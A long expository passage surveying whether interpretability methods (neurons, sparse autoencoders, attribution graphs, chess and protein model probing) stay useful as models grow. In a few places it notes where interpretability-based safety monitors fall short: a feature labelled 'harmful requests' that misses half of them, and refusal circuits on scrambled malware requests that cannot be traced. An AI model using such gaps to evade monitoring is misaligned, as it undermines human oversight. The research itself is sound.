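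Using activations instead of outputs made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. About the same number of SAE features was needed. Further tests on two Gemma models from Google supported the conclusion.

Arora and colleagues therefore undermine the inference, drawn from the 2023 study, that neurons are too muddled to be useful for studying large models, but they don't refute the study's scores. Bills and colleagues measured real neurons, not mixed outputs, so the correction doesn't apply to their results. A behaviour can also depend on only 200 neurons even if each of them responds to unrelated things. And concepts may still be spread across neurons. When Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet with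 the neurons in earlier layers, 82% of the features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3.

Readability aside, neurons have the advantage of completeness over SAE features. Neurons are the actual parts of the network, so a list of all of them leaves nothing out of the MLP blocks, while SAE features always leave some reconstruction error.

### Larger models have more abstract features

Bricken and colleagues' 2023 SAE work used a language model with a single layer, and a major concern was whether the method would work on commercial models. Templeton and colleagues showed in 2024 that it did, by training three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

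Many of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet are much more abstract than those in the one-layer model, where a typical feature helps predict common nouns in a general context such as biology. One Sonnet feature responds to errors in computer code. It is active when a programmer misspells a variable name in Python, C or Scheme, and when code divides by zero. It isn't active when the same misspelling appears in ordinary English.

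When the researchers strengthened this feature while the model was processing correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they suppressed it while the model was processing faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. So the label fits both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output.

This is good evidence that an abstract concept doesn't have to be hard for people to recognise. Templeton and colleagues chose the example because it was interesting, but they also used Claude 3 Opus to write and test explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features were significantly easier to explain. They didn't run the same test on models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether these features were as easy to explain as those of a smaller model.

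### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compared model sizes more directly. They trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. Each SAE could use only 32 features per token. Larger models needed SAEs with more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding features also reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

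A dictionary of a fixed size accounts for a smaller share of a model's activations as the model grows. This is one of the clearest measurements of declining legibility in language models, but it may be flawed. A larger model may represent more things at once, and a limit of 32 features per token would then leave more of its activations unexplained even if every feature were easy to find.

Gao and colleagues also worked out how the error for GPT-4 depends on the number of features in the dictionary, $n$, and the number active on each token, $k$. Their formula can be written as

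$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activations. A larger dictionary shrinks the first term but not the second, which doesn't depend on $n$. The table shows what the formula implies, and its last two rows extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries trained for the study.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
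|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 17 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

With 32 active features, halving the reducible error takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. Allowing more active features helps, but makes each explanation longer.

The largest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with this SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE preserved 98.2% of the layer's contribution by the more common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with deleting the activations. That percentage can be high even for a poor reconstruction, because deleting a layer's activations does so much damage.

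The comparison with computation is more relevant to whether SAEs keep up with capability. The SAE lost as much predictive ability as a model gains when its training computation goes from 10% to 100%, an increase on which developers spend enormous sums. However, this loss could come from small errors spread over everything GPT-4 does, rather than from missing its most advanced skills.

### Some of the error may not be missing features

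If the error consisted only of features that the SAE hadn't learned yet, bigger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by splitting the error into two parts. They used SAEs that other teams had trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For activations $x$, the split is

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + Bx + r$$

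where $\text{SAE}(x)$ is the reconstruction and $B$ is the fixed table of weights that best predicts the error from the activations. The product $Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder $r$ is the nonlinear error.

The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained undiscovered features. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across very different dictionary sizes when the number of active features was held fixed. Large SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as small ones did.

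Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on the nonlinear error alone. This SAE reconstructed the error less accurately than a similar SAE reconstructed the linear error, and its features were less interpretable. Leaving out the nonlinear error also worsened the models' predictions in proportion to the error's size.

The nonlinear error may contain information that the model doesn't store as a sum of a few directions, in which case researchers would need a different tool and not just a larger dictionary. But some of the error seems to come from the way sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work, because it fell noticeably when the researchers also used the output of SAEs from earlier parts of the network in the reconstruction. The experiments don't show that the problem gets worse as models grow, since the largest model had only 9 billion parameters and the constant error appeared in both Gemma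 models.

### Random networks have readable features too

A high explanation score shows that someone can predict when a feature will be active, but the feature may not be part of anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

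One study compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to copies whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. It trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on both. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. Given passages with certain tokens marked, the Llama model used each explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

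In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new set of random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Features from this control scored close to chance, so the judge wasn't giving every feature a high score.

A network with random weights can produce readable features because it treats identical tokens alike. Whenever the word "Texas" appears, the network starts with the same numbers and transforms them with the same weights, so an SAE may find a feature for "Texas". The label would be accurate, but the network wouldn't encode the fact that Texas is a state or that Austin is its capital.

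Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is clearly not this simple, since it covers many kinds of fault in several programming languages.

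Heap and colleagues also compared the same method across model sizes. Scores rose as the models grew, but so did the scores for random networks, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. Larger models were given larger dictionaries, which the researchers suspect made the features more specific and therefore easier to recognise. A rising explanation score can therefore reflect dictionary size instead of anything about the model, and the score may become less informative as models grow.

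### Features can miss examples of their own concept

Explanations can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" can score well because it fits every example that activates the feature. The mistake is visible only in sentences that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Gao and colleagues found that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

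A feature labelled "harmful requests" could have a similar gap. It might look perfectly readable because it is active only on harmful requests, yet be inactive on half of them. A monitor that relied on it would miss that half.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

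Most features scored well. In one SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested looked highly readable, with explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that seemed to fit them. Sensitivity was 0.2 or less for 23 of them.

To check whether the new texts were similar enough, the researchers showed people texts that had failed to activate a feature, without telling them so. People rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the texts that did activate it, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

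Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also declined with size in seven kinds of SAE trained on two models. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. If an SAE has a feature for algebra, its feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra problems, because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty.

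Tian and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary but not of the model. But if larger models need larger dictionaries, as Gao and colleagues found, researchers will run into the problem more often in larger models. The real decline may also differ from the measured one, because the test excluded rare features and those that depended on long passages. These exclusions removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

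### Readable features don't guarantee coverage

Explanation scores and sensitivity measure only the features that an SAE has found, so the features it missed cannot lower either one. An SAE that found only the few thousand most common concepts in a very large model, all of them easy to name, could score better than a much more complete SAE for a small model.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether feature labels still hold when a text changes language, script or wording, and finds the same pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. This suggests that labels don't become unreliable in a new way as models grow, at least over this range. But every SAE had 16,384 features, regardless of the model's size. If the trend Gao and colleagues found also holds for Gemma, that many features would account for less of the largest model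 than of the smallest.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether SAEs had features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in text. They found that an SAE with $n$ working features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in every $n$ tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

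The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet fell far short of that. About 65% of its 34 million features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million working features. Better training can reduce the share of dead features. Only 7% were dead in the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, so it had more working features than the Claude SAE, which was nominally twice as large. But even with no dead features, a dictionary of 34 million would be about 30 times too small for the concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

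Even if an SAE can describe a rare concept by combining common features, as in the New York City example, researchers have no single feature to label or monitor. They need to know which combination to look for.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with the same method would take much more computation than training the model.

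## Do computations stay traceable in larger language models?

A model could have features for Dallas, Texas and Austin and still answer the Dallas question from memory, without using its Texas feature. To find out how it reaches an answer, researchers have to trace how its parts affect one another.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the usual reasons for expecting tracing computations to get harder in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Larger models have more components that can interact and probably more superposition, and each word they produce may depend on more components through more complicated chains.

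Many of these components are attention heads. An MLP block processes each token separately, while an attention head copies information from one token to another. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information from "Dallas" near the beginning.

### Finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, made an early attempt to trace a circuit in a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined only how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer, not how it identifies the right answer. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the large version scored 68%.

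Using existing tools, the researchers found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) that accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When they ran the model on one question with these components' activations replaced by those from another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the second question.

Working out what the components compute was harder. Some of the heads find the label of the correct answer and copy it. The researchers guessed that these heads represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". They built a simplified version of the heads based on this guess, and it worked as well as the original on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to use a representation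 that is partly general and partly specific to the letters A to D.

The model's size may not be the cause of these gaps. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier studies of small models usually identified the relevant components without testing as closely what information passed between them. The same test might have revealed similar gaps in those explanations.

### The same method with more components

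*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the models use one group of attention heads to detect the repeated name, a second to steer attention away from it, and a third to copy the remaining name.

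All the models with at least 160 million parameters used largely this method, and they kept using it throughout training, even though individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing their function and others took over. But larger models tended to use more components, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

All but the weakest model became about equally good at these tasks, so the study varied size while capability stayed nearly constant. Researchers had more components to examine in the larger models, but few new ideas to understand. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, may be solvable in more ways.

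### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention heads predicts how concentrated its circuits are better than its size does. The study compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on three tasks. The first is the task with John and Mary. The second is induction, or continuing a repeated sequence. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in a text, the model should expect "Sally" after the next "Aunt". The study used random tokens so that the models couldn't rely on meaning. The third is recalling facts, such as the capital of France.

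For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them one at a time until the model's performance had fallen by 80% of the maximum possible drop. The table shows how many heads had to be removed. The recall figures include only facts that every model in the family could recall.

| Model | Total heads | John and Mary | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Over 20 (can't do the task) | 135 |
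| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives one removal in its table but eight in its text. The contrast between the families is large with either number.

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies. In standard attention, every head has its own way of computing all three. In grouped query attention, several heads share their keys and values, which saves memory. The output of head $i$ is

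$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g}$$

where $Q_i$ contains the head's own queries, $K_g$ and $V_g$ are the keys and values of its group, $d$ is the number of dimensions in each query, and the softmax function turns the matches into proportions that add up to 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so each set serves seven heads.

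Venkatesh suggests that when attention heads share keys and values, as in grouped query attention, the sharing creates bottlenecks that concentrate a circuit in a few places. Most leading commercial models use grouped query attention or something similar, so they may be easier to analyse than researchers have assumed.

### What the head counts can't establish

The results count against a simple rule that larger models have more spread-out circuits. Even within Pythia, only induction shows a steady increase, from 22 heads to 28, and its share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. The count also depends heavily on the test. When Venkatesh used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B got right, instead of only those that the smaller models also got right, the number of removals needed fell from 93 to four.

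The evidence that grouped query attention explains the difference between the two families is weaker. As Venkatesh acknowledges, they also differ in their training data, training methods and how they split text into tokens. Testing the explanation properly would require training matched models with and without grouped query attention.

The counts may also not be comparable between the families. According to Venkatesh, removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. If so, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.

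A more serious problem is where the bottlenecks are. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both the names and the facts is in the very first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so removing the head may break the model's processing in general, and the resulting failures don't show that the head handles names or facts specifically. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer and saw no damage. A better control would test whether the model can still do unrelated tasks without the first-layer head. This objection doesn't apply to the smallest Qwen model's handling of names, where the key head is in the last layer.

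General damage could also explain why the same Qwen heads mattered for easy and hard facts, which wasn't true in Pythia. A head that all processing depends on would matter for both, so this stability may not be the good sign for safety monitoring that Venkatesh takes it to be.

A circuit concentrated in a few heads can still be hard to understand. Removing a head can show that the model needs it, but not what it computes, and one head that does several jobs could be harder to explain than 28 that each do one. The list of important heads can also depend on arbitrary choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained two versions of a model to predict steps in simple proofs and listed the ten most important heads in each. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads, but much less when ties were broken at random.

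### How an attribution graph works

Counting attention heads gives a coarse picture of a model's computation. Attribution graphs, the method used to find the Dallas circuit, trace individual features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The first step is to train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains people have to follow, because one feature can replace a series of nearly identical features in successive layers.

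Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a model made of more readable parts, but it only roughly copies the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude the easiest predictions.

To study one particular prompt, the researchers therefore make two adjustments. They fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each token) at the values they had in the original model. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

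$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1 to the Texas feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explanation. People then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

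### A useful answer for about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The figure is an informal estimate for one model. Without a matching figure for a smaller or larger model, it can't show whether tracing gets harder with size.

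The simplified diagrams omit some paths. In the Dallas circuit, for example, the full graph connects Dallas to Austin directly as well as through Texas, so the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths for almost every prompt.

The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head draws on one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the option labelled B, but it didn't show how the model had picked 1945. That missing step is close to the one Lieberum and colleagues partly explained in Chinchilla by studying attention heads directly.

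Error nodes are another gap. They represent the transcoder's reconstruction error, which is analogous to an SAE's, and nothing in the graph explains where their contribution comes from. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes from circuits built from SAE features severely disrupts the model.

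A graph also covers only one prompt. In a review of the method by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to a record of a program running once. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Transcoders may also misrepresent how models do addition. They use many narrow features, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, while other research suggests that models use a more compact geometric method. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe this as shattering a computation into tiny pieces. They tested whether transcoders for the 18-layer model respond to small changes in input as the real MLP blocks do, and the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. If larger models need larger transcoders, the larger models' graphs could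 be less trustworthy, though the experiment didn't vary the size of the model. Their proposed replacement uses a few simple transformations for each input instead of single features. It stayed more stable as it grew, but people found some of the transformations hard to interpret.

### Planning circuits in five sizes of model

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the most direct comparison of attribution graphs across model sizes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it outputs that word.

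The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its graphs contained features for the planned word, which activated features for the right article. Switching off the planning features made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had the same kind of features, but far fewer were active when these models got the answer wrong.

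So the more capable model had a more complete circuit. For rhyming couplets, too, a readable circuit appeared only in the larger models. But the researchers were looking for a mechanism they could already describe, and the planning features accounted for only a small part of the total influence on the output. The study shows that one understandable mechanism becomes clearer as models improve, but it does not show what happens to the rest of the computation.

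It is also uncertain how far a circuit found in one model applies to another. Researchers have found the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 14B produced rhymes differently. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line leading to that word. Qwen-3 14B mostly carried forward the sound of the rhyme and selected a word near the end of the line.

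Hanna and Ameisen describe their study as the largest of its kind on open models, although 14 billion parameters is far fewer than Chinchilla had in 2023. They attribute this limit to a shortage of publicly available transcoders for large models. Searching for circuits also takes more computation as models grow. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods test or adjust every possible connection separately, and the number of possible connections between features grows with the square of the dictionary's size. It proposes a method that learns one circuit for a whole task instead.

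### From single answers to long reasoning

Like *ADAG*, Patel, Zhang and Hu's *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the reading of circuits. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of the features in a graph and had it sort the features into groups. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the intermediate step. It also annotated 1,000 graphs for continuations of Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out interesting ones for people to review. This makes it practical to examine many more graphs, but the method can't label what the transcoder missed.

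Long reasoning poses a different problem, because each graph explains only one token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and combines the results into one compact graph per sentence. This saves work but misses anything that happens at the other tokens.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into steps and estimates how much the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones, without examining the model's internals. In tests on four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. The method can show, for example, that a model's conclusion depends on its third step, but only examining the activations could reveal that the model relied on something it never wrote down.

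## What can people read in models that know more than they do?

The language models in the tracing experiments learned mainly from human writing, so it isn't surprising that people recognise some of their concepts. Olah's prediction of alien concepts applies to models that surpass people, and narrow models provide the nearest available test. Some play board games better than any person. Others are scientific models that learn from protein or DNA sequences, which people didn't write and can't read.

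### Human concepts in a chess program that taught itself

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The network and the search together play far better than people, but most interpretability work on AlphaZero examines the network. The network is small by current standards, with about 24 million parameters in the 20 layers of its main body, roughly a third as many as the smallest Pythia model.

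McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network contains concepts that human players use. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Some of the concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had turned human chess knowledge into formulas. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe by

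$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value for position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Stockfish's overall assessment of a position combines many of these concepts, and probes on the middle layers predicted it with a score above 0.75. Probes also read many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, developed the concepts in much the same way.

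The researchers repeated the probing throughout training, which shows how readability changed as one network got stronger without getting bigger. Many human concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time the network's choice of moves also changed rapidly. But after about 100,000 steps, probes on the last layers got worse at predicting one of these concepts, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, which compares the two sides' pieces.

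This looks like a small version of Olah's curve, but alien concepts aren't needed to explain it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in its early layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at every stage. This may be partly because each probe could use only a few activations and so did badly on concepts spread across the chessboard.

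In one case, the probe's errors had an explanation any chess player can follow. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish, and in every one White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's human-written formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search looks further ahead during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for it, so the two disagreed.

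Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. The drop is weak evidence for that description, because it shows only that familiar concepts became harder to read, which could have happened for the reasons McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero. Showing that the deeper layers contain alien concepts would require identifying at least one of them.

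### Extracting concepts that grandmasters didn't have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people could learn. They began with two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected chess positions where the two chose different moves. Any concept that explained the difference was one AlphaZero had learned late in training, so it was more likely to be advanced.

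For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred continuation and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates them:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ contains those for an inferior one. In practice the difference has to exceed some margin, or $v=0$ would satisfy every condition. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, limits the concept to a few activations. The inequality reverses for plans that work by avoiding something.

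Most of these directions were not useful, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether another AI could learn the concept each direction represented. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on examples of the concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage, including the requirement that the student start below 20% agreement, eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

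The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from grandmaster games and on positions from AlphaZero's own games, then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

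Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four. They attempted about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
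| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each of the 13 concepts counts as one observation, the spread of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. With that larger error, the improvement is less certain but still unlikely to be pure luck.

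It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the AI student, they had no control group that studied random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway.

### What learning an alien concept looks like

One puzzle shows how unfamiliar and familiar ideas mix. The grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the protection of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count, yet White ends up better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

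Every step of this plan makes sense once somebody points it out. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two after studying.

Even so, nobody could say exactly what the concept was. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but they warn that their description may miss much of it and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. The grandmasters learned it from examples, without a description. Experts can therefore learn to use a concept that nobody can write down, which makes it legible in one sense but not the other. The second sense matters more to a safety reviewer, who has to tell other people what a model is doing.

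The study comes closer than anything in Go to what *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls microscope AI, which means learning about the world by studying a model's internals instead of having the model act. Filan had complained that Go players learned only from the programs' moves. The study used AlphaZero's activations to locate its knowledge and choose puzzles for the grandmasters, but the grandmasters also learned from moves rather than from the activations themselves.

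Because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable, their results show that some of AlphaZero's new concepts are learnable, but not that most are. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the first filter may have been ordinary chess ideas, patterns that applied to a single position, or important concepts that the student couldn't learn from a small set of examples. The most alien concepts would be among these rejects, but nobody has sorted them, so the failure rate doesn't show how many new concepts are unlearnable.

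### Protein models and the databases people compare them with

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings. Nobody can tell what a protein does by looking at a string of several hundred letters, so researchers can use these models to test whether legible concepts depend on human-written training data.

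The models clearly learn some real features of proteins. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, describes an analysis in which up to 63% of a model's strongest attention links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this doesn't prove the model relies on the structure to make its predictions.

Unlike interpreters of language models, biologists also have large databases of laboratory findings about particular stretches of protein. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used one of these, Swiss-Prot, to check SAE features from ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of ESM-2's smallest version, which has 8 million parameters. They then compared the features with 433 annotated concepts, such as zinc-binding regions.

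To decide whether a feature matches a concept, they combined two numbers. Precision, $P$, is the fraction of the feature's active positions that fall inside regions annotated with the concept. Recall, $R$, is the fraction of those regions in which the feature is active at least once. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and they counted anything above 0.5 as a match. Their definition of recall makes a big difference. One feature is active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme whose annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long. If recall counted every amino acid in the region, it would be 0.011 and the feature would score about 0.02. Counting regions instead gives a recall of 1 and a perfect score. The second answer seems fairer, since the feature picks out the right enzymes every time, but it shows how much the share of "understood" features depends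 on the scoring rule.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, about a quarter of the total. Across all the layers, fewer than 20% did. No layer had more than 46 neurons that matched one. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, the only matches left were hundreds of features that tracked single amino acids, much as features in random language models tracked single words.

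### Does the share change with size?

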